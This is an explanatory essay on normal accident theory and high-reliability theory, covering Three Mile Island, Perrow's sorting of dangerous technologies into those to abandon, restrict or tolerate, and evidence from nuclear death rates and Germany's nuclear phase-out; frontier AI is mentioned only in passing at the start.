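# What normal accident theory and high-reliability theory prescribe for dangerous technologies, including frontier AI

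## What are the two accident schools, and where do they disagree?

Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory are two bodies of research on organizations that run dangerous technologies. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, founded normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He held that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. High-reliability theory began a few years later at the University of California, Berkeley, where researchers sought out organizations that did hazardous work and hardly ever failed. Both schools studied much the same kinds of technology, such as reactors, aircraft and weapons, but Perrow concluded that society should give some of them up, while the Berkeley studies became a source of guidance on managing them. The same choice between giving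 up a technology and managing it now arises for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them.

### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, the main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes what followed. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the pipes that carry cooling water through the reactor, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. The control room instruments showed it closed, so the operators didn't realize that cooling water was pouring out as steam.

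After the chain reaction stopped, radioactive decay in the core kept producing about as much heat as a 55-megawatt reactor, according to *Three Mile Island and Bhopal*, a study of the lessons from the two accidents. Nobody can turn that heat off, so the core had to stay under water. No instrument measured the water over the core, and the operators judged it by the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the same circuit. That level was high, and the tank was at risk of filling completely. Operators are supposed to avoid that, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. The core overheated and partly melted. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the campaign group TMIA, reports that the valve stood open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

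Very little radiation got out. The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people around the plant received an average of about 1 millirem above the normal background. A chest X-ray delivers about 6 millirem.

The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident blamed nearly everyone, but the operators most of all. Perrow (1981), who had written a paper for the commission, thought this was a mistake. His *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* draws on testimony to the commission to show how little the operators could have known. For instance, the relief valve's indicator showed only whether a signal had been sent to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

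The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also cut back the emergency water. That plant was running at about nine percent of capacity, and its core was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built both reactors, wrote a memo urging a warning to other plants. The memo passed between departments for months, partly because some of the company's own experts feared that leaving the water on would overfill the pressurizer. The company sent it out only after Three Mile Island, nineteen months after the engineer wrote it. The new instructions then proved dangerous at another plant and ended up closer to the old ones. Perrow emphasized this history because an operator has to decide about the water before knowing which kind of accident is under way.

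### What makes an accident "normal"

Perrow defined a normal accident as one in which several failures interact in a way nobody foresaw, in a system too tightly coupled to stop them from spreading. He called such accidents normal because the way the system is built means one will happen sooner or later, not because they are common. He contrasted them with discrete accidents, in which one part fails or one person makes a mistake, the backup works, and somebody fixes the fault. Perrow observed that owners and managers like to call their accidents discrete because the label implies that "the system will not be abandoned".

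Two properties produce normal accidents. The first, interactive complexity, is the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in unplanned or hidden ways. At Three Mile Island, the water level in the pressurizer was ordinarily a good guide to the water in the core. With a valve stuck open and steam forming in the core, it was no longer reliable. The pressurizer seemed to be filling up while pressure in the core was low. Faced with contradictory readings, the operators did what people generally do and picked the interpretation that fit something they had seen before.

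A tightly coupled system has no slack, so a failure in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, a tightly coupled process has to finish within a certain period once it starts. Many health care organizations are complex, but by that test only hospitals are also tightly coupled. The reactor at Three Mile Island was an extreme case because its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty minutes for other manufacturers' designs.

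Complexity and speed are each manageable alone. If a system is complex but slow, operators may be confused at first, but they have time to work out what is happening. If it is fast but simple, designers can foresee how a failure will unfold and prepare for it. When a system is both complex and fast, a failure can spread before operators understand it.

Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that adding safety equipment has limits, because designers can only build backups for failures they have imagined, and the backups can fail too. Each backup also adds parts, and so adds interactions. He also argued that tight coupling and complexity require different kinds of authority. Tight coupling calls for central control, because one operator who departs from the prescribed sequence can upset everything else, but complexity calls for decentralized control, because only someone free to improvise can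 deal with a failure that no procedure covers. Perrow thought no organization could satisfy both demands without changing the system itself.

Three Mile Island is a less tidy example than this suggests. According to an American Nuclear Society (ANS) article, the accident resulted from two fairly minor design omissions, and correcting either one would have prevented it. Perrow's reply to this sort of claim was that an investigator can always find the warning that mattered after an accident, but beforehand it sits among thousands of others (utilities were sending the NRC some 2,000 event reports a year). That is a fair point about warnings in general, but it is weaker for this accident, because the Babcock & Wilcox memo identified the operators' error quite exactly, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had separately described much the same sequence. Their knowledge didn't reach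 the control room, which one could just as well call a failure of management.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, went further and concluded that Three Mile Island was not a normal accident. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he also argued that the theory covers only a very small class of accidents and that its concepts are badly defined. Perrow applied the term sparingly. He did not count the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 or the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 as normal accidents, so the theory people most often cite to explain industrial disasters excludes two of the worst of the period.

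### The Berkeley project

The high-reliability school started from the observation that some high-hazard organizations were doing far better than expected (Bourrier, 2011, *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*). The research literature of the time implied that organizations working under such conditions would fail sooner or later, but these mostly didn't. The observation came from three researchers who began working together in the mid-1980s: Todd La Porte, a Berkeley political scientist who, like Perrow, had contributed to the Three Mile Island inquiry; Gene Rochlin, a physicist who had moved into the study of technology and politics; and Karlene Roberts, who studied behavior in organizations.

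The group chose three organizations to study: the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, the electric power operations of Pacific Gas and Electric in California, and peacetime flight operations on two of the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, the *Enterprise* and the *Carl Vinson*. It also studied Pacific Gas and Electric's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Bourrier says the plant was added later, while Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, lists it among the original three. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts wrote that in these organizations "devotion to a zero rate of error is almost matched by performance".

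A high-reliability organization is one that runs a hazardous technology under a demand for failure-free performance and nearly always meets it. Roberts repeats a list of criteria that Rochlin drew up in 1993, several of which concern outside pressure. The organization must stay safe to continue operating, but it must also keep up its service, and it cannot easily trade one for the other. It also cannot learn mainly by trial and error, because its first error might end its operations. Many organizations that do risky work don't meet this definition. The Berkeley group never counted NASA as a high-reliability organization, for example.

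Bourrier's *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, a longer version of the same history, describes how the researchers worked. Over three years, a team went to sea for five to ten days at a time, observed from different parts of the ship, and typed up notes every few hours. They reported that decisions followed the chain of command in routine work and passed to whoever knew most when things sped up. This bears directly on Perrow's argument about authority, because if they are right, an organization can have central control and improvisation after all, at different moments.

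The group picked its cases because they were successful, and never meant to test a large sample. Its studies are therefore good evidence that a hazardous operation can run for long periods with very few failures. They are much weaker evidence of why it does, since less fortunate organizations might have had the same habits.

### How the two schools became rivals

The political scientist Scott Sagan turned these two lines of work into a debate. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons, and began by presenting the two theories as opposites. Sagan called the Berkeley view optimistic and Perrow's pessimistic. The essay *High reliability organizations* quotes a passage in which he credits the optimists with the plausible belief that well-designed and well-managed organizations can make up for the weaknesses of the people in them.

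The following year La Porte and Perrow both replied in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management*. La Porte's "A Strawman Speaks Up" denied that the theories compete and described the Berkeley research as following on from Perrow's. According to Bourrier, Perrow rejected the idea that the Berkeley work grew out of his own, and he suspected that the Berkeley researchers had lost their objectivity by spending so long alongside the people they studied.

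La Porte was right that the two schools' claims are logically compatible. A kind of system can be bound to have a serious accident eventually even if a particular organization running it has had very few. But Sagan did not invent the dispute. The Berkeley group's early papers already argued against Perrow, and Roberts complained in 1988 that Perrow looked at organizations the way an engineer would. The dispute also had practical consequences, because anyone who takes a good record as proof that people can master a technology has a reason to keep using it, and Perrow did not want his theory used to support that conclusion.

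The accident record hasn't settled the disagreement so far. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) note that a reader can take Sagan's near misses as evidence of how lucky the United States was, or of how well its defenses held. They think both schools classified their cases carelessly. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex and tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he rated much lower, has a long history of fatal accidents. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred complexity and coupling partly from a rough idea of how often accidents happened, which would make his classification circular.

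The Berkeley cases have a similar weakness. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors with few, controlled handoffs between them, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that someone can correct a mistake before it causes an accident. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert their planes. If so, these cases don't disprove Perrow's theory, because he was writing about tightly coupled systems.

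A low accident rate is a poor test of a theory about rare events, because Perrow could always reply that the accident has not had time to happen yet. He said something close to this in 1981, when he gave nuclear power another "five or ten years of grace". That reply makes the theory hard to refute, which is a weakness.

### Three practical questions

Much of the dispute comes from conflating three decisions a society has to make about a dangerous technology: whether to have it at all, how to build and distribute it, and how to run it day to day.

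Perrow wrote mostly about the first two. The 1981 article ends by arguing for doing without nuclear power. Reactors then supplied about twelve percent of American electricity, and Perrow pointed out that the country had more than twice that much non-nuclear capacity in reserve for peak demand. In the 1984 book, he weighed technologies by their catastrophic potential (the harm their worst accident could do, above all to bystanders and future generations) and by what the alternatives would cost. He preferred small, loosely coupled arrangements for building and distributing them. For example, he would rather let rivers occasionally flood thinly settled plains than put a huge dam above a crowded valley.

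The high-reliability school has mostly studied operations, such as training, cross-checking and attention to small failures. Its founders did not set out to give advice even on these, and it was other people who turned their observations into recommendations. "Making things work better was not the reason for our being there," Rochlin wrote in 1996. Bourrier quotes him with some irony, given how many companies and hospitals now want the high-reliability label.

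The two schools partly overlap. La Porte also wanted to know whether the technology itself could be designed to be easier for regulators to inspect. Perrow accepted that better training and tougher regulation would prevent many ordinary nuclear accidents, but denied that they could eliminate what he called normal accidents.

Still, people often offer an answer to one of these questions as if it settled another. If Leveson and colleagues are right, air traffic control owes much of its safety record to its design, so a company that copied only the controllers' habits would not match that record. Conversely, telling the crew of a working reactor that accidents are inevitable gives them nothing to do differently.

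Reducing a technology's risk through good management doesn't settle whether to have the technology. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster each year, and excellent management cuts this to 1 in 1,000. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one disaster falls from about 26 percent to about 3 percent. The high-reliability school could fairly call that a great success, but whether 3 percent is tolerable depends on what the disaster would do, who would suffer it, and what people would lose by getting the same benefits some other way.

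## Which technologies did Perrow say to abandon, restrict or keep?

In the last chapter of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow sorted dangerous technologies into three groups: those to abandon, those to restrict, and those to tolerate and improve. He judged each by how bad its worst accidents could be and what society would lose without it. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power but keep aviation, which shares many of the same engineering problems.

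### Why not just make them safer?

Perrow began from the premise that everything people build can fail. A failure can start in the design, the equipment, the procedures, the operators, the supplies or the surroundings. Usually a backup limits the harm, but in a complex system two small failures occasionally combine and defeat the backups.

In *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Collins quotes an example from Perrow's book of a failure that someone installing a coffee maker would have little reason to foresee. An airliner was over Iowa at night when a bundle of wires chafed behind a coffee maker. One wire shorted to the coffee maker, and the extra current burned the insulation off several others. A circuit breaker should have cut the power but didn't, although it worked in later tests. The crew got no warning lights and couldn't dump fuel. They landed 21,000 pounds overweight, without landing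 flaps or reverse thrust, and ran off the end of the runway.

Perrow thought that adding safety equipment often made things worse because it added complexity. He relied partly on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who studied failures that disable several components at once. According to Perrow (1999), the updated edition of *Normal Accidents*, Hagen showed that adding spare components, engineers' main defense against such failures, was also their main source. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that a safety committee had insisted on adding, and that wasn't on the blueprints, came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, made the same complaint about regulators who added safety devices wherever they could.

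In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) dispute this step of Perrow's argument. They agree with him about spare components, but rank these among the least effective ways to make a system safe. Engineers can instead replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary complexity, or separate parts that don't need to affect each other. They also don't have to foresee every accident, since some protections, such as lifeboats on a ship, help regardless of the cause.

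This is a good objection to the claim that safety measures always add complexity. It is a weaker objection to Perrow's policy, because he allowed for redesign. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, he wrote that society should abandon the systems with the most catastrophic potential, scale them back sharply, or completely redesign them. He also observed there that jet engines are simpler than piston engines, and that people might eventually find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable. In 1984 he had thought reactor designs could improve somewhat, but not enough. Any reactor has to get rid of heat for days after it shuts down, whatever its design.

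Perrow also considered whether stricter organization, such as something like military discipline in a plant, could make up for bad design. He thought this discipline would be bad for workers and would stop them from improvising.

SINTEF's *organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report from a Norwegian research institute, puts these steps in a sensible order. A system's owners should first try to reduce its complexity and loosen its coupling. If they can't, they should match the organization's structure to the system. They should discard a system with catastrophic potential only if both steps fail. By then they have to expect a serious accident eventually, and the decision depends on whether society could bear the accident and how much it would lose by giving up the system.

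### Who gets hurt

Perrow divided the victims of accidents into four classes. First-party victims are the operators and other workers on the site. Second-party victims are people who use or visit the system but don't control it, such as passengers on a ship or a driver delivering to a chemical plant. Third-party victims are bystanders, such as people on the ground where an airliner crashes. Fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations, whom radiation or toxic chemicals may harm long after the accident.

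He gave the later classes more weight because the number of people at risk generally rises steeply from one class to the next, while they know less about the risk and get less in return for it. Airlines pay their pilots and take passengers where they want to go, but someone born near a contaminated reactor thirty years after the accident got nothing from the electricity. Consent also weakens from class to class, although Perrow didn't treat it as all or nothing. A worker who badly needs a job isn't really free to turn it down, and bystanders can't easily move away when every large city has an airport and perhaps a reactor nearby.

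A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* quotes the passage in which Perrow explained his scoring. He ignored first-party victims. For second-party victims, mostly passengers, he counted more than 100 deaths as a catastrophe, and added that a threshold of 200 would not have changed his analysis. He gave no threshold for bystanders and future generations, but ranked the technologies roughly by the scale of their possible accidents. He wrote that nuclear power, nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA (genes that scientists transfer from one organism to another) could cause accidents that were "very, very large indeed". Accidents at chemical plants and on ships with toxic cargoes would normally kill hundreds of bystanders, not thousands or millions.

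Mining regularly kills miners but few other people, so it hardly registers as catastrophic when workers are left out. Perrow was asking which technologies society should refuse to have at all, and he thought deaths on the job called for better management and regulation instead.

### The three groups

Perrow then charted technologies by the cost of alternatives and by what he called net catastrophic potential, which covered both normal accidents and accidents in which a component fails in a foreseeable way. He said to abandon the technologies in one corner of the chart, which could do enormous harm and would be cheap to replace. He said to restrict those in a band around that corner, and to tolerate and improve the rest. Dick Piccard's course review of *Normal Accidents* lists most of the placements. In the book, Perrow also puts airliners, fossil-fuel power plants and automobiles among those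 to tolerate and improve.

| Group | Technologies | Perrow's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons | The possible harm is enormous, and society could do without them at a bearable cost |
| Restrict | Some marine transport, recombinant DNA research and production | Society can hardly do without ships but could make them safer with considerable effort; the benefits of DNA work justify some risk, but less than people were running |
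| Tolerate and improve | Chemical plants, airliners and air traffic control, mining, fossil-fuel power plants, highways and automobiles | The potential for catastrophe is lower or the alternatives are expensive, and modest efforts would bring improvement |

Recombinant DNA shows how much the second axis matters. Molecular biologists themselves raised the alarm about it in the early 1970s. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, worried that an experiment might create a hybrid of unknown infectivity that could survive in humans. Perrow put the worst case in the same class as a reactor disaster, but he wanted to restrict the work rather than end it because gene splicing could provide things that people couldn't easily get otherwise. For example, scientists had already made bacteria produce human growth hormone.

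The scheme does less to explain why Perrow treated ships and chemical plants differently. He thought the worst accidents of both would kill bystanders in the hundreds, and society can't readily do without either. But he put some shipping in the middle group and chemical plants in the third. He separated them by how each industry behaved, which neither axis measures. He thought chemical companies corrected their mistakes to some degree, while the shipping industry would need much more pushing.

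Perrow had some grounds for his view of shipping. The captain of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* took a shortcut through the Scilly Islands, off the southwest tip of England, to save about six hours. British Petroleum's agent had warned him that if the ship missed high water at its port in Wales, it would have to wait five days. He went through at full speed, met fishing boats and turned too late, and the ship spilled 100,000 tons of oil. Better equipment didn't necessarily help either. Collins describes how ships that used to stop or crawl in fog began to speed through it once they had radar, and then collided. Perrow thought new safety technology at sea had mostly allowed owners to demand more from their crews.

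### Nuclear power and air transport

Perrow classed both aircraft and nuclear plants as complex and tightly coupled, though he rated the airways (the routes and their control) as simpler. He put aircraft and nuclear plants in different groups because the grouping also depends on the remaining questions, which he answered differently for each.

The worst airliner accident kills a few hundred people, nearly all of them passengers, though some people on the ground may die too. The harm doesn't continue into the next generation. At Three Mile Island, hydrogen exploded inside the containment building and produced about half the pressure the building was designed to withstand. If the building had failed, the wind could have carried radioactive material over nearby towns. Moving reactors wouldn't reliably prevent this, because nowhere in North America is always downwind of the surrounding population.

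Only aircraft can cross an ocean in a few hours, but electricity can come from non-nuclear fuels, and the United States had plenty of spare generating capacity at the time. Perrow admitted that closing the reactors would cause "serious" economic disruption, but thought this "might be better than a nuclear accident that contaminates a populated area".

Flying also gives people many chances to learn. Airlines lose money when their planes crash, and pilots and controllers were sending over 4,000 reports a year to a NASA-supervised incident reporting system that protected most of them from punishment. Perrow's figures in the 1999 edition suggest that there was still much room to improve by known means. The accident rate in Africa was 26 times the American rate, and in 1996, 16 percent of the world's airlines had 70 percent of the accidents.

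The nuclear industry had much less experience to learn from. At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, it had accumulated about 500 reactor-years of operation, but fewer than 35 of them were at plants as large as Three Mile Island. Thirty-five reactor-years are too few to show that disasters are rare at large plants. Even if large reactors had a catastrophe once every 50 reactor-years on average, there would be about an even chance of seeing none in 35.

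Perrow's position on nuclear power depended on two estimates that could change: how dangerous the plants were and how dangerous the alternative was. At 81, he said in IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident* that nuclear plants could be safer than he had thought, and that he had become more afraid of the alternative, global warming. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, he returned to his earlier position. Looking back on *Normal Accidents* in *The Montreal Review*, he wrote that society should abandon the existing plants because nobody could decentralize them or break them into smaller modules. Readers who disagree with either judgment can still use his method to see what they disagree about.

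### Perrow against the risk assessors

The usual way to make such decisions was to estimate the probability and size of each harm, convert the harms to money, and compare the total with the benefits. Perrow disliked nearly everything about this, including putting a price on lives, especially when the company that stood to profit set the price. Ford, for example, had decided not to protect the fuel tank of its Pinto car, and General Motors had rejected its engineers' warning that the Corvair would flip over without a $15 stabilizing bar.

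Perrow also objected that totals don't show who bears the losses. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had pointed out that any program that only redistributed wealth would fail a cost-benefit analysis, because the transfer costs something and adds no wealth. Perrow thought risk assessors made the same mistake with deaths. They count fifty people who die in car crashes across a state over a holiday weekend the same as fifty who die in one town of a hundred, though the deaths in the town also destroy a community.

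Risk assessors often pointed out that the public accepts far greater dangers from smoking and driving than from reactors. They distinguished voluntary risks from involuntary ones, but Perrow found this too crude. Commuters have little choice about driving to work, but they control the car. Vacationers choose to fly, even though they can't do anything about the condition of the plane. Smoking was hardly a free choice for soldiers who got five cigarettes in every field ration and came home addicted. Perrow argued that people reasonably demand more safety where they have no control and where someone else imposes the risk for profit.

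Perrow admired one group of risk researchers, the company Decision Research in Oregon, which had asked experts and members of the public to rate thirty activities. The two groups largely agreed about which risks were dreaded, uncontrollable or potentially catastrophic, but disagreed about which activities were riskiest overall. The experts' answers followed the death statistics, while the public gave more weight to uncertainty, catastrophe and harm to future generations. Perrow thought the public had a point, and he defined an expert as someone who solves problems faster than other people but runs "a higher risk than others of posing the wrong problem".

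Perrow would consider a technology with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 50,000 people much worse than one that kills 50 people every year, even though both cause 50 deaths a year on average. The victims of the larger accident would probably be neighbors and relatives of one another, and its effects might last for generations. He would also ask where the figure of 1 in 1,000 came from. If experts say that an accident happens once in three hundred years and it then happens almost at once, people can reasonably wonder whether the experts were wrong.

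Perrow's best argument is his doubt about the probability, which applies even if one accepts cost-benefit analysis in principle. He was less convincing when he wrote that society should avoid a technology that causes mistaken fears because the fears are real. By that rule, a successful scare campaign against a vaccine would be a reason to withdraw the vaccine. In the 1984 review *Beyond Body Counts*, Kelman, a Harvard professor of public policy, found Perrow's account of risk assessment insightful at times but oversimplified. The Columbia reviewer added that "catastrophic potential" was itself mostly a body count. That seems right. Perrow also weighed harms against benefits, but he trusted the probabilities less and cared more about who the victims were.

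### Does the method work?

Perrow described his scores as impressionistic. He had no unit for either axis, and his treatment of the economics was thin. The scores could also be badly wrong. He had expected accidents at chemical plants to kill hundreds of people, but in December 1984, months after his book came out, a gas leak from a plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people nearby. He later explained that catastrophes are rare because so many conditions have to coincide. The US government counted 17 releases in America over twenty years that could have been as bad as Bhopal, but the wind, the warning or the number of people nearby was different each time. This explains why disasters like Bhopal are rare, but his original score was still wrong.

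The best defense of Perrow's scoring is that sorting technologies into three groups doesn't require much precision. A reactor disaster that makes a region uninhabitable is so much worse than an airliner crash that no reasonable change in the scoring would reverse their order. This defense fails for technologies near the boundaries between groups, and it is weakest for the cost of alternatives. Perrow's low figure for giving up nuclear weapons is especially doubtful, since he himself called unilateral disarmament "a risky venture" and a theory of accidents can't establish whether nuclear weapons prevent wars.

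*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* examines the difficulty of refuting Perrow's theory, which also matters in practice. If a nuclear operator accepted his reasoning, running its plants well would do little to get nuclear power off his list of technologies to abandon. The operator would have to change the design or show that the alternatives were worse than Perrow supposed.

The omission of routine pollution matters more. Perrow was writing about accidents, so he left out the harm a plant does while working normally. The Columbia reviewer called this "strangely myopic" in a writer so concerned about future generations. It also biases the book's central comparison. Perrow named "safe coal-fired plants" among the alternatives to nuclear power and said they had no catastrophic potential. But a coal plant's smoke harms people every day without any accident, and those victims don't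 appear on the horizontal axis.

A fairly easy fix is to count pollution as part of the cost of alternatives. If replacing reactors means burning more coal, the resulting deaths and warming count against giving up nuclear power. Perrow did roughly this when he told IEEE Spectrum about his fear of global warming. But this fix can change his conclusion about nuclear power, his main example.

Hopkins made the broadest objection, arguing that normal accidents are so few, and the concept so vague, that the theory has very little to offer policy. Perrow's own estimates support the claim that they are few. American nuclear plants were filing about 3,000 event reports a year, and he guessed that a tenth described accidents and that 5 to 10 percent of those accidents were normal ones. That leaves perhaps 15 to 30 a year, nearly all minor. The charge of vagueness has some force too, since Perrow was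 inconsistent about Fukushima. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists he used it to illustrate the cascading disasters that normal accidents bring, but in his retrospective he said it had not been a normal accident.

SINTEF replies that the theory is also useful for less extreme systems. Railways, for example, are tightly coupled because two trains on the same track can't swerve to avoid each other, so the theory implies that railways need central control and detailed operating rules. Interviews with Norwegian railway staff gave this some support. This advice is useful for running a railway, but it has little to do with deciding which technologies to have.

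A better reply is that Perrow's three groups never depended on normal accidents alone. His horizontal axis included foreseeable component failures, and an evacuation harms a town just as much whichever kind of accident caused it. He could consistently say that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident and still count both as reasons to give up nuclear power. This leaves normal accident theory with a smaller role. Its main use in the decision is to answer an operator who admits that the worst case is terrible but promises to prevent it, because Perrow argues that with some systems nobody can honestly make that promise. If a technology's worst accident is modest, society can usually let the operator try, which is why Hopkins is right that the theory settles few decisions.

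## What happened when that advice was followed or ignored?

Most countries with nuclear power kept it, against Perrow's advice, and two disasters followed. Germany gave it up and burned more coal as a result, and the extra smoke probably killed far more people than its reactors would have. American authorities treated recombinant DNA roughly as Perrow prescribed for his middle group of technologies, restricting it early and loosening the rules as evidence came in. By the mid-1980s, nobody was known to have been harmed by it.

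### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the death rates

In 1984 Perrow expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade, and the reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded two years later. The next accident on that scale came at Fukushima in 2011, after an earthquake and a tsunami. Perrow later blamed both disasters on management, so his correct forecast supports his theory less than it seems to.

The number of people Chernobyl killed is still in dispute. According to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020), thirty people died in the accident or within weeks of it. UN scientists attribute about 4,800 cases of thyroid cancer to the radiation, in people who were under 18 at the time, most of whom had drunk contaminated milk. Thyroid cancer is very treatable, so perhaps 96 to 385 of these people will die of it. People disagree mainly about the effect on the millions who received tiny doses.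 If any dose raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size, the total runs into the thousands. In 2005 the World Health Organization estimated 4,000 deaths, and other estimates from that period ranged from 16,000 to 60,000. The UN's radiation committee has since concluded that the general public's exposure was too low to expect such effects.

Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* assumes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, where the evacuation killed far more people than the radiation did. It divides the total by all the nuclear electricity generated worldwide from 1965 to 2021 to get a death rate per terawatt-hour. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. The figures for fossil fuels include deaths from air pollution as well as accidents.

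| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The fossil fuel rates come from European plants with good pollution controls, and worldwide they could be four to nine times higher. The nuclear rate depends on the estimate of Chernobyl deaths, but even an estimate of 60,000 would put it at about 0.6, less than a quarter of the rate for gas. Nuclear power would have had to cause about 2.4 million deaths to match coal's rate.

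Perrow could fairly reply that an average means little when one accident can dominate it. Nearly all of hydropower's deaths came from the 1975 failure of the Banqiao Dam in China, which killed about 171,000 people. Without that accident, hydropower's death rate would be 0.04, about the same as nuclear power's, so a good record so far doesn't rule out a much worse accident. But if a reactor accident had killed as many people as Banqiao did, nuclear power's death rate would be about 1.8, still lower than that of gas.

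The extra weight Perrow gave to bystanders and future generations doesn't support his conclusion either, because coal smoke harms bystanders and most of the people who will live with the warming from coal are not born yet. The death rates, however, leave out the loss of land and communities after a nuclear accident, which was a large part of what Perrow feared.

### What Germany's phase-out cost

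Before 2011, Germany got about a quarter of its electricity from 17 reactors. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had negotiated a phase-out around 2000, and Angela Merkel's government later postponed it. After Fukushima, some 250,000 people took to the streets and Merkel reversed course. Eight reactors closed for good that year. The last one shut down in 2023, according to Agora Energiewende's *What are Germany's nuclear, coal and fossil gas phase-out strategies?*

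In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated what the closures up to 2017 had cost. They trained a machine learning model to predict each power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, the weather and other factors, then ran it with and without the closed reactors and compared the results. They used a model because a comparison of the years before and after the closures would also have included the effects of changing fuel prices and of the many wind and solar plants Germany was building.

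The closures cut nuclear output by about 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal generation was 28.5 terawatt-hours higher than it would have been without them, gas generation was 8.3 higher, and net imports were 10.2 higher. To estimate the deaths this caused, the researchers calculated how much extra fuel each plant burned and how much sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxide and soot this produced. They then applied existing estimates of how pollution from plants in those locations harms people's health, and arrived at more than 1,100 extra deaths a year.

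That number is uncertain. As a check, Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors near the plants and counted only people living within 20 kilometers. This gave about half the damage, or roughly 550 deaths a year. The lower figure probably misses people, since smoke travels further than 20 kilometers, but it gives a reasonable idea of how much the estimate depends on the method.

They estimated that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year in total, mostly from the deaths, and that avoiding nuclear accidents and waste saved $0.2 billion. Assuming that accidents and waste were ten times as costly raised the savings only to $2 billion. With a much lower value for each life, the cost was still $6.4 billion. The published article, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year but reaches the same conclusion.

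Using the highest estimate of what Fukushima cost, about $750 billion, the working paper calculated that the closures would be justified if the chance of a Fukushima-scale accident in Germany over 21 years were at least one in three. The actual chance was probably far smaller. The paper cites a statistical study of past accidents, which estimated a 50 percent chance of an accident at least that bad somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors. Even using the 60-year figure, its chance over 21 years would be about 1 percent if German reactors were as risky as the average.

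Perrow distrusted experts' probabilities, but this estimate comes from actual accidents, not engineers' calculations about their own designs. He also thought that deaths in one disaster were worse than the same number spread out. Suppose a nuclear accident in Germany would have killed 50,000 people, more than twenty times the toll at Fukushima. At the same odds, that averages about 23 deaths a year, against 1,100 from coal smoke. Perrow would have to count each death in the disaster nearly fifty times as heavily as a death from smoke to prefer coal. Some people might, but that is a lot to ask of those living near the coal plants.

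Defenders of the phase-out point out that German coal use fell. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) report that coal generation rose from 272 terawatt-hours in 2011 to 299 in 2013, then dropped to 241 by 2018, while wind, solar and biomass grew enormously. *Nuclear and Coal Phaseout*, from Austria's climate ministry (BMK), makes a similar defense. The fall in coal use is compatible with the 1,100 deaths. As Grist explains, renewables more than replaced the reactors' output, but if the reactors had stayed open, the same wind and solar power could have displaced coal instead, and Germany would have burned about a third less coal for electricity.

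A better defense of the phase-out is that Germany wouldn't have built so much wind and solar power without it. Ramana and Delumeau trace the boom to 2002, when the phase-out first became law. By 2018, annual output from wind, solar and biomass had grown by 184 terawatt-hours, more than three times what was lost to the closures. If most of that growth depended on giving up nuclear power, the phase-out may have saved lives overall. But the evidence for that link is mainly that the two happened together. When Jarvis and colleagues assumed a modest effect, with the 2011 decision adding 30 terawatt-hours a year of renewable power by 2020, the annual cost fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion.

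Mark Delucchi, a research scientist at Berkeley, told Grist that the study had answered too easy a question, since everyone already knew that coal was worse than nuclear power. He thought the important question was how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels. He is right about the long run, because where wind and solar can replace reactors, closing them costs money but causes few deaths, and Perrow's case gets much stronger. But a country closing reactors while it still burns coal has to decide which to close first, and Germany chose the reactors. With the harm from coal smoke included, replacing reactors was much more costly than Perrow assumed in 1984, and on the German numbers nuclear power did not belong among the technologies to abandon.

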